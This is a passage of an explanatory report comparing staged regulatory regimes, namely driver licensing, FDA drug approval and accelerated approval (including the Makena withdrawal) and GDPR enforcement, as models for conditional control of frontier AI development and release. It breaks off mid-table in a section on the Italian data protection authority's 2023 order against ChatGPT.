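# Drug approval, data protection and gene-editing rules as models for staged control of AI

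## What is staged, conditional control of a technology?

Staged, conditional control is regulation that lets a technology advance only step by step and requires its developers to meet stated conditions before each step. Governments use it for technologies that have real benefits but could cause serious harm, when nobody can fully measure the harm before some use begins. New medicines go through such steps between the laboratory and the pharmacy. European data protection law applies a looser form to the use of personal data, and the rules that keep edited human embryos out of fertility clinics are a stricter form.

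Since 2023, lawmakers, researchers and heads of AI companies have debated a similar scheme for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who asked the US Congress for an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Both proposals for licensing and objections to it came from several sources. Many of the objections came from libertarian writers who would rather rely on companies' own rules and on lawsuits after a harm.

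The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) states the idea plainly, requiring that genetically modified organisms be introduced into the environment "step by step". Developers reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, and each step depends on an evaluation of how the earlier ones affected human health and the environment. A developer needs an authority's consent before any release, and satisfactory field tests before selling the organism. The first consent to sell lasts for a fixed period, and the authority can revise any of its conditions on renewal. The preamble justifies this care on the grounds that living organisms can reproduce and cross borders, and that their effects may be irreversible.

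### The six parts of a staged regime

A staged regime has six parts, and driver licensing is a simple example that has all of them. In New South Wales, Australia, a new driver moves from a learner licence to two provisional licences, P1 and then P2, and finally to a full licence.

1. The thing regulated is the unit that the rules attach to. Here it is the driver, whose record follows them from car to car. In other fields it may be a molecule, a use of data or a medical procedure.
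2. A checkpoint is a point in development or use that nobody may pass without permission or proof. A learner reaches one before driving alone, another before moving from P1 to P2, and a last one before the full licence.
3. The burden of proof settles who must make the case, and so what happens in case of doubt. The learner must show competence. The state does not have to show that the learner is dangerous, and a learner who proves nothing stays a learner.
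4. The evidence demanded is whatever counts as making the case. Corrective Services NSW, in a guide to the licence, lists at least twelve months as a learner and a log book with 120 hours of practice. Service NSW describes a computer test in which the learner reacts to traffic situations on a touchscreen, and then a practical driving test.
5. The exit condition is what someone must show before a restriction lifts. According to the NSW Government's *Provisional P2 licence* page, a P2 driver may not exceed 100 km/h, have any alcohol in their system or drive a high performance vehicle. The driver can leave that stage after 24 months without a suspension for unsafe driving.
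6. The power to reverse lets an authority take back a step that it has already allowed. Each suspension adds six months to the P2 stage. After a court disqualification the driver loses all the time served on that licence and must start the 24 months again.

Each part can be strict or lax independently of the others. After the driving test, the New South Wales scheme mainly requires time and a clean record, which are easy to check but weak evidence of skill. A regime can also require excellent evidence but have no practical way to undo what it allowed, as with a modified organism that has spread in the wild.

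Graduated licences seem to save lives, at least among the youngest drivers. *Graduated Driver Licensing*, a summary by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, cites a national evaluation that credited such schemes with cutting the fatal crash rate of 16-year-old drivers by almost 20%. It also cites a 2011 study that found no comparable benefit at ages 18 and 19. Part of the gain may therefore come from keeping teenagers off the road for longer rather than from making them better drivers. The same doubt applies to any rule that delays a technology, because a delay helps most if someone learns something during it.

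### Bans, liability and disclosure

A permanent ban has no exit condition, so new evidence cannot end it unless the law changes. A moratorium halts one kind of activity for a fixed time or until developers meet certain conditions. It counts as a staged control if someone is responsible for judging whether developers have met those conditions, and is otherwise hard to distinguish from a permanent ban.

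Under liability, a company decides when to sell its product and pays damages afterwards if the product does harm. The prospect of paying affects what the company does beforehand. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, distinguish liability from withdrawal regulation, under which an authority can order a product off the market, and from authorization regulation, under which the authority also controls entry. Industries mix these tools. A new drug takes twelve years on average from preclinical testing to US approval, while the tests before the Boeing 737 MAX airliner was authorized lasted less than two. Henry and colleagues suggest that aviation relies more on the threat of liability. Two 737 MAX airliners later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

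Disclosure duties require a company to give information to a regulator or the public but leave the decision with the company. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers of certain powerful AI models to report test results to the government. Carpenter and Ezell use it as an example of testing rules that are not tied to approval. The EU's AI Act also contains disclosure duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act lists technical documentation and a public summary of training data. For the most capable models, the FAQ also lists heavier duties, such as assessing and reducing risks.

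Drug approval, data protection law and the rules on embryo editing control technology in three different ways. A company may not market a new medicine until a regulator has accepted the evidence from its trials. Under data protection law, an organisation can usually begin using personal data without asking a regulator first, but it has duties to meet, and the regulator can order it to stop if it breaks the rules. Embryo editing is under a halt with conditions for lifting it. Many countries forbid clinics to start a pregnancy from an edited embryo, and scientific bodies have set out what researchers would have to show before that could change.

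### Approval regulation

Approval regulation combines required testing with a regulator's power to refuse the next step based on the results. Carpenter and Ezell insist on both parts, so their definition excludes market-entry controls that don't require experiments and required experiments whose results don't affect any decision. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for applying the method to AI, uses nearly the same definition but in some cases extends the veto to development, so a company might need permission before building a product as well as before selling it.

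The same proposal describes a case from before the United States had such a system. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company's own laboratory cleared a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, without testing it for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law then required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

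Testing and veto strengthen each other. Because the regulator can reject an application that rests on poor experiments, it can influence how companies run them, and the experiments give it evidence on which to base a refusal. Companies also test more than they otherwise would, since the regulator's standard for a launch is likely to be higher than their own. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies earn more from their newest products than from old ones, so even a profitable company wants to stay in good standing with the agency that will judge its next application.

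Companies' conduct after approval fits this account. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The approvals came with 85 commitments to do further research, and five years later the companies had fulfilled 26 of them. The FDA could still have withdrawn a drug, but it had already given the companies the permission they were waiting for.

### The life of a frontier AI model

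Developers train an AI model, evaluate it, deploy it internally, release it and later modify it, and a regulator could place checkpoints at these steps. The steps overlap, and developers repeat some of them.

Developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples, many of them from the internet. In pre-training, the model learns general abilities from this data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, or rewards some of its outputs and penalises others, until it is useful and behaves as the developer wants. The trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which *Certified Safe* compares to a single computer file. Anyone who obtains the weights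 can run the model without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars it may have cost to make.

Companies have to plan a large training run well ahead because they must reserve the computing power. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) counts a model's life from the start of the large pre-training run and expects the developer to estimate the computation beforehand. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, so an authority can learn of a model before it exists. Training is also harder to undo than the steps after it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, points out that a company can end the risks of using a model by no longer using it, but that thieves could still steal the stored weights.

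An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Developers alternate between post-training and testing, and usually run a fuller set of evaluations before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, covers risks including help with chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, and hacking. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It kept the previous version's biological safeguards. The results of METR's outside tests on AI research matched the company's own assessment. Anthropic made these judgments under its own policy, so it had to make the case for its model and also decided whether that case was good enough.

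Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model, before or without public release. Staff may use the model to write code or to help build the next one, and outsiders know little about this use. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

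A developer can release a model through its own servers without sharing the weights. Users reach the model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which connects it to their own software. The developer can watch for misuse, add filters, choose its customers and withdraw the model. It can also offer different levels of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

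The other route is to publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Open weights have large benefits for research and for firms and countries with less money. But once copies are in circulation, the developer cannot recall them and a regulator has very little power to reverse the release. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody is monitoring it.

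The legal meaning of release differs slightly from the technical one. The AI Act's term is "placing on the market", which covers both APIs and downloads. The European Commission interprets it as also covering a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others.

AI models keep changing after release. The developer updates its model and connects it to new tools. Other companies train it further for their own purposes, build scaffolding around it (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps), or train a smaller model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. These changes can alter the risk. Carpenter and Ezell see them as a problem for any approval scheme, because they make it hard to say when there is a new product that needs its own approval.

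The European Commission treats everything the original developer does after pre-training as work on the same model, and developers of the most capable models must assess their risks throughout. An outside company takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, some thirty times the amount at which the Commission would ordinarily class a new language model as general-purpose.

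## How does drug approval control a medicine from first human dose to withdrawal?

In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission before it gives an experimental drug to a person, and again before it sells the drug. In between, it runs trials on growing numbers of people, and the agency can stop them. Once the drug is on sale, the agency can change the terms, order more studies or withdraw its approval. Companies reliably meet the conditions set before sale, because they earn nothing from a drug until they do. They have a much worse record on the conditions that apply afterward.

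The regulated unit is the molecule. The duties fall on the sponsor, the company that prepares and submits the application. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the sponsor need not be the company that discovered the drug.

### Animal tests and the 30-day wait

Researchers discard 5,000 to 10,000 candidate compounds for each drug that the FDA approves, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *From Lab Bench to Bedside* (2014). They test the compounds they keep in the laboratory and in animals to assess whether each is safe enough to try in people.

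The company then files an Investigational New Drug application (IND). According to FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, the application must contain the animal results, including toxicity data, and explain how the company makes the drug. It must also include the plan for each trial, called a protocol, and any data from earlier use in humans. An FDA team that includes a doctor, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist has 30 days to review the application.

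An investigational new drug application (IND) takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, and the trial may then go ahead, unless the agency orders a clinical hold (FDA, 2001). The company has to supply the evidence, but the FDA has to find any problem and act on it before the deadline.

Companies have considerable freedom in designing their trials. They can ask the FDA for advice at any stage and need not follow it, provided the trials meet federal standards. But they must tell the agency about new protocols and serious side effects as they arise. Carpenter and Ezell note that the agency therefore sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail.

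### Clinical holds

A clinical hold is an FDA order that prevents a trial from starting or stops one already under way. If the trial is under way, the company may not enrol anyone new, and patients already taking the drug normally have to stop. The FDA can let them continue if stopping would endanger them.

According to FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the agency can stop a Phase 1 trial, the first kind in humans, if it exposes people to unreasonable and significant risk, if the application contains too little information to judge that risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the brochure they receive contains misleading information about the drug. In later phases the agency can also stop a trial whose design is clearly too poor to meet its aims, since patients would run a risk in a trial that taught little.

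The FDA's examples of reasons for a hold include an impurity that could harm people and animal studies that don't cover the dose the company wants to give. A company can also expect a hold if its drug has a high potential for sudden, unpredictable reactions and it plans to dose all the volunteers at once instead of waiting to see how the first ones respond.

Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, FDA officials try to settle the problem with the company before ordering a hold. They can order a hold by telephone but must send written reasons within 30 days. To have the hold lifted, the company must answer every deficiency in the letter. The FDA then has 30 days to review the answer. The trial can't resume until the agency gives notice that it may, whereas a new trial can start if the agency doesn't respond.

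A company that disagrees with a hold on a trial can ask the FDA to reconsider through the agency's ombudsman and dispute procedures. If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA may class the application as inactive. The agency says that holds are rare and that it more often sends comments meant to improve a trial.

### Three phases of trials

In Phase 1, researchers look for a dose that people can tolerate. They start from the animal data, adjust the dose and watch for acute side effects. They usually test the drug in healthy volunteers, but they test cancer drugs in patients who have the cancer being treated.

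In Phase 2, researchers give the drug to a few hundred patients who have the disease. That is too few to establish that the drug works, but the results show more of its side effects and help researchers design the next trials. In Phase 3, researchers test whether the drug benefits a specific group of patients. These trials also supply most of the safety data, because they are larger and last longer.

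The FDA's guide gives the rough share of drugs that move on from each phase. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, calculated newer rates from 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023, each covering one drug for one disease. The table shows both sets of figures as failure rates.

| Step | Participants | Usual length | Share that fail, FDA | Share that fail, Chancellor |
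|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–100 | Several months | About 30% | 52.7% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 67% | 72.0% |
| Phase 3 | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 70–75% | 45.0% |
| FDA review | None | 6 or 10 months | Not given | 8.2% |

Multiplying Chancellor's four success rates (0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918) gives 0.067, so about one in fifteen programmes that enter Phase 1 ends in approval. The FDA's figures give a similar success rate, between 6% and 7% over the three phases, but with far more of the failures in Phase 3.

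Chancellor attributes the early failures to a change in how companies use Phase 1. More than 75% of programmes passed it in 2006–08 and fewer than 40% in 2021–23. Companies increasingly enrol patients at this stage and look for early signs that the drug works, so they can drop a weak candidate before paying for large trials. The chance of reaching approval from Phase 1 also varies by disease. It is 19.1% for blood disorder programmes and 4.7% for cancer programmes.

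The FDA rejects only a small share of the drug candidates that fail. Companies abandon most candidates on their own, sometimes for reasons unrelated to safety or efficacy. Chancellor names a lack of market potential as a leading cause. But the FDA's veto influences many of these decisions, since a company knows roughly what evidence it will need and can stop once it no longer expects to get it. Carpenter and Ezell write that the experiments are the main cost of approval regulation and that the agency's decision adds little. BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, puts the average time from Phase 1 to approval at 10.5 years.

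### The application and the label

After finishing its trials, a company submits a marketing application containing the trial results, manufacturing data and a proposed label. Under the FDA's guide, the application should include adequate data from two large, controlled trials. The agency relaxed this standard in February 2026.

According to the FDA's *Priority Review*, the agency aims to decide on a drug within ten months, or six if the drug has priority status. The FDA has agreed with the industry to meet these targets for 90% of applications. For new drugs, it counts from a filing date 60 days after submission, so companies wait about twelve months, or eight with priority status. If the FDA misses a target, the company must still wait for a decision.

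The FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones from fiscal year 2024 in the first round of review, according to preliminary agency data. Chancellor gives a success rate of 91.8% for this step, which suggests that many companies resubmit a better application.

The FDA approves a drug for an indication, meaning a stated disease and group of patients. The label gives the indication, the dose and the known risks. Carpenter and Ezell stress that the label draws on the required trials and that examining its proposed text is an important part of the officials' review. The FDA can have the label changed later. The most serious warnings appear in a box at the top.

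The FDA allows some drugs with serious risks to be sold only with restrictions, under a programme called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy. The programme may limit the drug to trained prescribers or certified pharmacies, or require a laboratory test before a patient receives each supply. This lets the agency approve drugs it might otherwise have to refuse. Scrip's *US FDA approves 24 NMEs/novel biologicals in 2008* dates this power to March 2008, when the FDA also gained the power to order studies after approval. Officials struggled throughout that year to apply both powers to applications already under review.

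### Surveillance after approval

Even a trial with 3,000 participants can miss a rare harm, so the FDA keeps monitoring a drug after approval. It collects reports of adverse events, inspects factories and examines other health data. It can also require further trials, known as Phase 4, which often involve several thousand patients.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, has examined this system as a possible model for regulating AI. It notes that the FDA analyses companies' data itself and sometimes reaches different conclusions from the companies. Doctors, insurers and whistleblowers provide a further check when the official process has been too lax.

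Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, measured how often the FDA acts on safety problems after approving a drug. They followed all 560 new drugs that the agency approved from 2001 to 2019 until the end of 2024, with a median follow-up of 12.1 years. The FDA took a safety action on 130 of them (23.2%), which could be a withdrawal for safety reasons, an added boxed warning or an official safety communication. Approval therefore often came before the FDA knew about a risk that it later thought worth a public warning. A communication can be a fairly mild step, however, so a safety action does not necessarily mean that a drug was too dangerous to sell.

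The study also compared drugs from before and after March 2008. Within five years of approval, the FDA had acted on 20.7% of the older drugs and 14.4% of the newer ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, it could mean either that the drugs were safer or that the agency was less watchful. Among drugs the FDA acted on within five years, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. This is better evidence that surveillance improved, although it is based on only 91 drugs.

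Some of the drugs had a breakthrough designation, which the FDA gives to promising treatments for serious diseases to speed up their development. These drugs reached their first safety action in about a tenth of the time other drugs took. The agency may have known less about them at approval, but doctors may also have watched them more closely.

### Accelerated approval

Some patients would die before ordinary trials finished. In 1992, after patients campaigned for more flexibility, the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions and fill an unmet need. A company may sell such a drug on provisional evidence if it then runs a confirmatory trial.

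The provisional evidence usually concerns a surrogate endpoint, which is a laboratory measurement, scan or physical sign that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". In cancer, the surrogate is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. Shrinkage appears within months, while a trial may need years to show that patients live longer. The FDA can also accept an intermediate clinical endpoint, which shows that a drug changes the course of a condition in a way that probably leads to the benefit patients want.

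If the confirmatory trial shows a real benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, or other evidence shows that the drug is not safe or effective, the agency may withdraw the approval through a faster procedure than usual.

The accelerated approval programme has brought important drugs to patients early. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* names pembrolizumab for advanced melanoma as one that became essential to cancer treatment. But a failed confirmatory trial can only reduce the company's sales, so the company has less reason to complete the trial quickly.

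The European Union deals with this partly through an expiry date. A 2006 Commission regulation created the conditional marketing authorisation, which lasts one year at a time. The company must apply for each renewal, and the European Medicines Agency then reviews the drug's benefits and risks again, along with the company's progress on the studies it still owes. Once the data are complete, the drug can move to a standard authorisation, which initially lasts five years.

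An American accelerated approval has no expiry date, so the FDA must act to remove the drug, which stays on sale during any delay. Under the European rule, an authorisation lapses unless the company seeks renewal. This guarantees a regular decision, but regulators can still renew the authorisation year after year while the studies run late.

### Makena

On 3 February 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a weekly injection of a synthetic form of the hormone progesterone. The approval covered women who were pregnant with one baby and had already had a spontaneous preterm birth.

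The approval relied mainly on a single trial from 2003. Of the 463 women in it, 55% of those who received a placebo gave birth before 37 weeks, against 36% of those who received the drug, according to the medical publisher MDedge (2020). The trial did not show that fewer babies died or fell ill, and it was not designed to test that. The FDA judged that fewer early births would probably mean healthier babies and ordered a second trial to find out.

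Doctors did not wait for it. By 2017 an estimated 75% of eligible patients were receiving the drug, according to another MDedge article.

The second trial, PROLONG, appeared in October 2019. It covered 1,708 women at 93 centres in nine countries, according to CMA Joule, a company owned by the Canadian Medical Association. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) states that the drug made no significant difference to births before 35 weeks or to deaths and illness among the babies, and had no effect on births before 32 or 37 weeks. The trial therefore neither confirmed the hoped-for benefit nor reproduced the effect for which the FDA had approved the drug.

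Removing Makena from the market took another three and a half years. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal on 5 October 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing nine days later. The agency granted the request in August 2021. After more than a year of disputes over documents and other preparations, the hearing took place from 17 to 19 October 2022, with Witten presiding.

Covis, which by then owned the drug, accepted that the second trial, PROLONG, had not confirmed the benefit to babies, but argued that this did not invalidate the first trial. PROLONG had enrolled women at lower risk, most of them outside the United States, and fewer women in its placebo group gave birth early than in the first trial. Covis said PROLONG was therefore too small to detect an effect. It also offered new analyses in which the drug seemed to help women with a more severe history.

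The drug centre's scientists had looked for such differences. They found no group in PROLONG for which the drug worked, and no sign in the first trial that its effect depended on the risk factors Covis named. When they applied one of the company's new analyses to the first trial, the apparent pattern did not recur. One of the company's new measures counted stillbirths and miscarriages the same way as live births.

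An advisory committee of outside experts voted 15–0 that PROLONG had not verified a benefit to babies. Thirteen members also voted that the evidence as a whole did not show that Makena reduced preterm birth, while one voted that it did and one abstained. The FDA's commissioner and chief scientist withdrew the approval on 6 April 2023. Their decision also covered eight generic versions (FDA, 2023). The FDA acknowledged that some stock was already in circulation.

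Makena's history shows how an early approval can make a drug harder to test. American doctors had come to regard the treatment as standard care, so the FDA asked for only a tenth of the participants to come from North America. The manufacturer later argued that the foreign recruitment cast doubt on the result. Its objection had some basis, since the women in the two trials did differ. But neither side could easily have repeated the trial on American women while most eligible patients were already taking the drug.

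According to Fortune (2023), this was the first time the FDA had formally forced a drug off the market after approving it on promising early data. In every earlier case, the manufacturer had withdrawn its drug once the agency made clear it intended to act. This time the company resisted, and it kept its drug on sale for two and a half years after the FDA proposed withdrawal.

### How well companies meet the later conditions

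*Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (Moore and Furberg, 2014) reports that companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 study commitments for drugs approved in 2008. They had submitted results for eight more, bringing the total to 34, or 40%. The study covers only twenty drugs from one year, and some of the missing studies may not yet have been due.

Moore and Furberg also found that the FDA had approved the expedited drugs after efficacy trials with a median of 104 patients, compared with 580 for the others. Studies done after approval matter more when researchers know less about a drug at the time it is approved.

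*Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), from the American Association for Cancer Research, describes a study of such drugs that Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff published that year in the medical journal *JAMA*. The FDA granted accelerated approval for 129 cancer indications between 2013 and 2023. The researchers focused on the 46 from 2013 to 2017, for which companies had had at least five years to run a confirmatory trial.

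For 20 of the 46 (43%), the trial had shown a clinical benefit, which the researchers defined as longer survival or better quality of life. For 19 (41%) it had shown no such benefit, and seven had no results yet, according to a summary of *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024). Oncology Nursing News' *Less Than Half of Recently Approved Cancer Drugs Show a Clinical Benefit* reported that 57% had not shown a benefit, which includes the seven without results.

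The FDA nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 approvals (63%) to regular approval. Companies withdrew ten, and the other seven were still pending after a median of 6.3 years. At least nine indications therefore received regular approval without evidence that patients lived longer or better.

The researchers found that 40% of all 48 conversions from the full decade rested on overall survival. Another 44% rested on progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse, and most of the others rested on tumour shrinkage. In one case the FDA granted regular approval even though the confirmatory trial had failed.

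Survival is a demanding test in slower cancers, because later treatments can also affect how long patients live and hide the first drug's effect. Cliff accepted this and suggested relying more on quality of life for such cancers. Cliff's main worry was that the FDA gives up much of its leverage when it converts an accelerated approval to a regular one, because it then has more difficulty making the company finish its trials or withdrawing the drug. The agency had converted the approvals of seven drugs on response rates alone.

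For cancer drugs without a shown benefit, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 between 2013 and 2017, but many confirmatory trials are still late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of the 67 American approvals still awaiting confirmation (27%) had passed their deadline, compared with 4 of 78 in China. Single-arm trials have no control group, so they leave particular doubt about whether patients would have done as well without the drug.

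A long delay before regular approval also seems to be a bad sign about a drug. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer indications that moved from accelerated to regular approval. Those with the greatest benefit in their confirmatory trials tended to receive regular approval sooner, while those with low benefit or safety concerns at the outset took longer. A regulator that waits for overdue results may therefore leave some of the weakest drugs on the market longest.

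Many approvals based on surrogate endpoints are granted outside the accelerated programme. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, summarises a 2026 study of adult cancer drugs. Over two decades, most of the approvals were regular ones that extended an existing drug to a new use based on surrogate endpoints. The companies that received them did not have the accelerated programme's duty to confirm a benefit afterwards.

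### Changes since 2022

Congress tightened accelerated approval in a law of 29 December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants the approval, and companies must report their progress every six months. The law also simplified withdrawal, and an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency could now withdraw these approvals more quickly (Medical Xpress, 2024). Congress exempted cases already in progress, so Makena went through the old procedure.

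Starting the confirmatory trial earlier deals with one problem in the Makena case, because researchers can recruit patients before the drug becomes standard care. It does not settle which results should count as confirmation. If the FDA accepts another surrogate endpoint, a company can meet its deadline and still leave patients unsure whether the drug helps them.

The changes of 2026 mostly reduce what companies must do before approval. On 18 February, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, then head of the agency's centre for biological products, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one pivotal trial would be the default for new drugs. Approval rests mainly on pivotal trials, and the FDA had generally asked for two since the 1960s. Makary and Prasad argued, according to BioPharma Dive, that modern technology lets the agency and the company concentrate on designing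 one better trial.

The change is smaller than it sounds because Congress had already allowed the FDA in 1997 to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with confirmatory evidence, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains. The new default still requires confirmatory evidence. Cancer companies have long worked this way. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined all new drugs from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one.

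A second trial protects against luck. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in both of two independent trials. Makena's first trial was clearly positive, but a second with almost four times as many women found no benefit. Makary and Prasad could fairly reply that a larger and better first trial might have given the right answer alone. The safety of the new default depends on whether the FDA actually insists on better trials and on how strong the confirmatory evidence has to be.

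Former senior FDA officials were concerned instead about how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). The policy has nonetheless lasted through the year. On 3 December 2026, Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* advised companies on how to plan their supplies around a single trial.

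The FDA also wants companies to reach their first human trial sooner. Its *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (June 2026) proposes a pilot in which companies would prepare applications with research institutions and submit them in parts. One aim is to improve the applications so that fewer need a clinical hold. The agency asked for public comments before starting the pilot. It also told companies which manufacturing data they need for a first trial, since some had been sending more than necessary. It estimated that this could save them 6 to 12 months.

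Bespoke gene therapies do not fit the ordinary sequence, because a product may suit only one patient in the world, which makes a Phase 3 trial impossible. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug designed for that child's mutation. The drug changed the DNA of liver cells, so the child cannot pass the change on.

In November 2025 Prasad and Makary outlined a "plausible mechanism" pathway for these cases. The developer would identify the precise biological fault, show that the treatment acts on it and confirm that the treatment reached its target. It would then compare the patient's health with the known course of the untreated disease. After successes in several patients, the FDA could approve the method for wider use, and the developer would have to keep collecting data on safety and lasting benefit. The agency issued draft guidance on 23 February 2026, according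 to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

This would partly change the unit the FDA regulates. Each patient may receive a different molecule, so evidence from one molecule has to support the use of the next, and the FDA has to judge how similar two products must be for this to be reasonable. The pathway also relies heavily on research after approval, the stage where companies have most often fallen behind.

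## How does data protection law restrict and pause the use of data, including for AI?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, lets an organisation use personal data without first obtaining a licence, but it must have a legal ground for the use, be able to prove that it complies and, in risky cases, assess the dangers beforehand. National data protection authorities can order changes, stop the use or impose fines. They have paused several AI services and training plans, and sometimes obtained changes within weeks. They have found it much harder to reach final decisions that survive in court.

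GDPR regulates processing, which covers almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person. The duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For a single AI product, a developer may collect web pages that mention people, train a model on those pages, store users' conversations and generate new statements about people. Each kind of processing needs a justification.

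### Duties before processing starts

A controller needs one of six lawful bases to process personal data. The three that matter most for AI are consent, the need to carry out a contract with the person, and legitimate interests. Legitimate interests lets a controller process data without consent if the purpose is proper, the data is necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Banks use this basis to screen payments for fraud, and AI developers often use it for training because they cannot ask everyone whose name appears on a web page. People can object to processing on this basis, and the controller must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. A controller needs a further justification to process data on health, religion, political opinions and some other sensitive matters.

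The controller must also be able to demonstrate that it complies, so it formally bears the burden of proof, as the applicant does in drug approval. But it can start processing data with weak evidence of compliance, because usually nobody asks to see that evidence until an authority investigates.

Article 35 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, especially if it uses new technology. In the assessment, the controller describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, analyses the risks and sets out how it will reduce them. The duty covers, for example, large-scale use of health data and automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal effects.

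If a high risk remains despite the planned safeguards, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has eight weeks to respond in writing if it thinks the plan would break the law or the controller has not dealt with the risks properly. It can take six more weeks for a complex case, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Prior Consultation*. It can also pause the deadline while it waits for information it has requested. A missed deadline does not count as approval, and the authority can still prohibit the processing later.

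GDPR's prior consultation requirement is its closest equivalent to the FDA's 30-day review before a first drug trial, but a controller that judges its own safeguards sufficient does not have to consult the regulator.

### Orders, fines and the lead authority

Article 58 gives the authorities powers of increasing severity. They can issue a warning or reprimand, order a controller to comply by a set date, order data to be erased, and restrict or ban processing temporarily or permanently. The Garante (2026), Italy's data protection authority, used the mildest of these powers when it warned people who use platforms such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff to fake other people's voices or images.

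A temporary restriction works much like a clinical hold, but a data protection authority often learns of a problem from a complaint or the press, after the service has gained many users.

Fines for breaching the basic principles or disobeying an order can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is half as much for skipping an impact assessment or a required consultation.

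A company with its main base in an EU country deals chiefly with that country's data protection authority, called the lead authority, which consults the others before deciding. Lawyers call this arrangement the one-stop shop. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority, the DPC, leads many of the largest cases. A company with no base in the EU can face every national authority separately. In urgent cases, any authority can still take provisional measures in its own territory for up to three months.

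### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, before it had a base in the EU. On 20 March 2023 a data breach affected some users' personal data and chat queries. The Garante opened an investigation after reading press reports, and on 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT in the country.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Garante objected that OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data, had no proper legal basis for training on that data, and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.

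On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions. The conditions and deadlines in the table come from the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement published the next day. The last column shows what followed.

| What OpenAI had to do | Deadline in 2023 | What followed |
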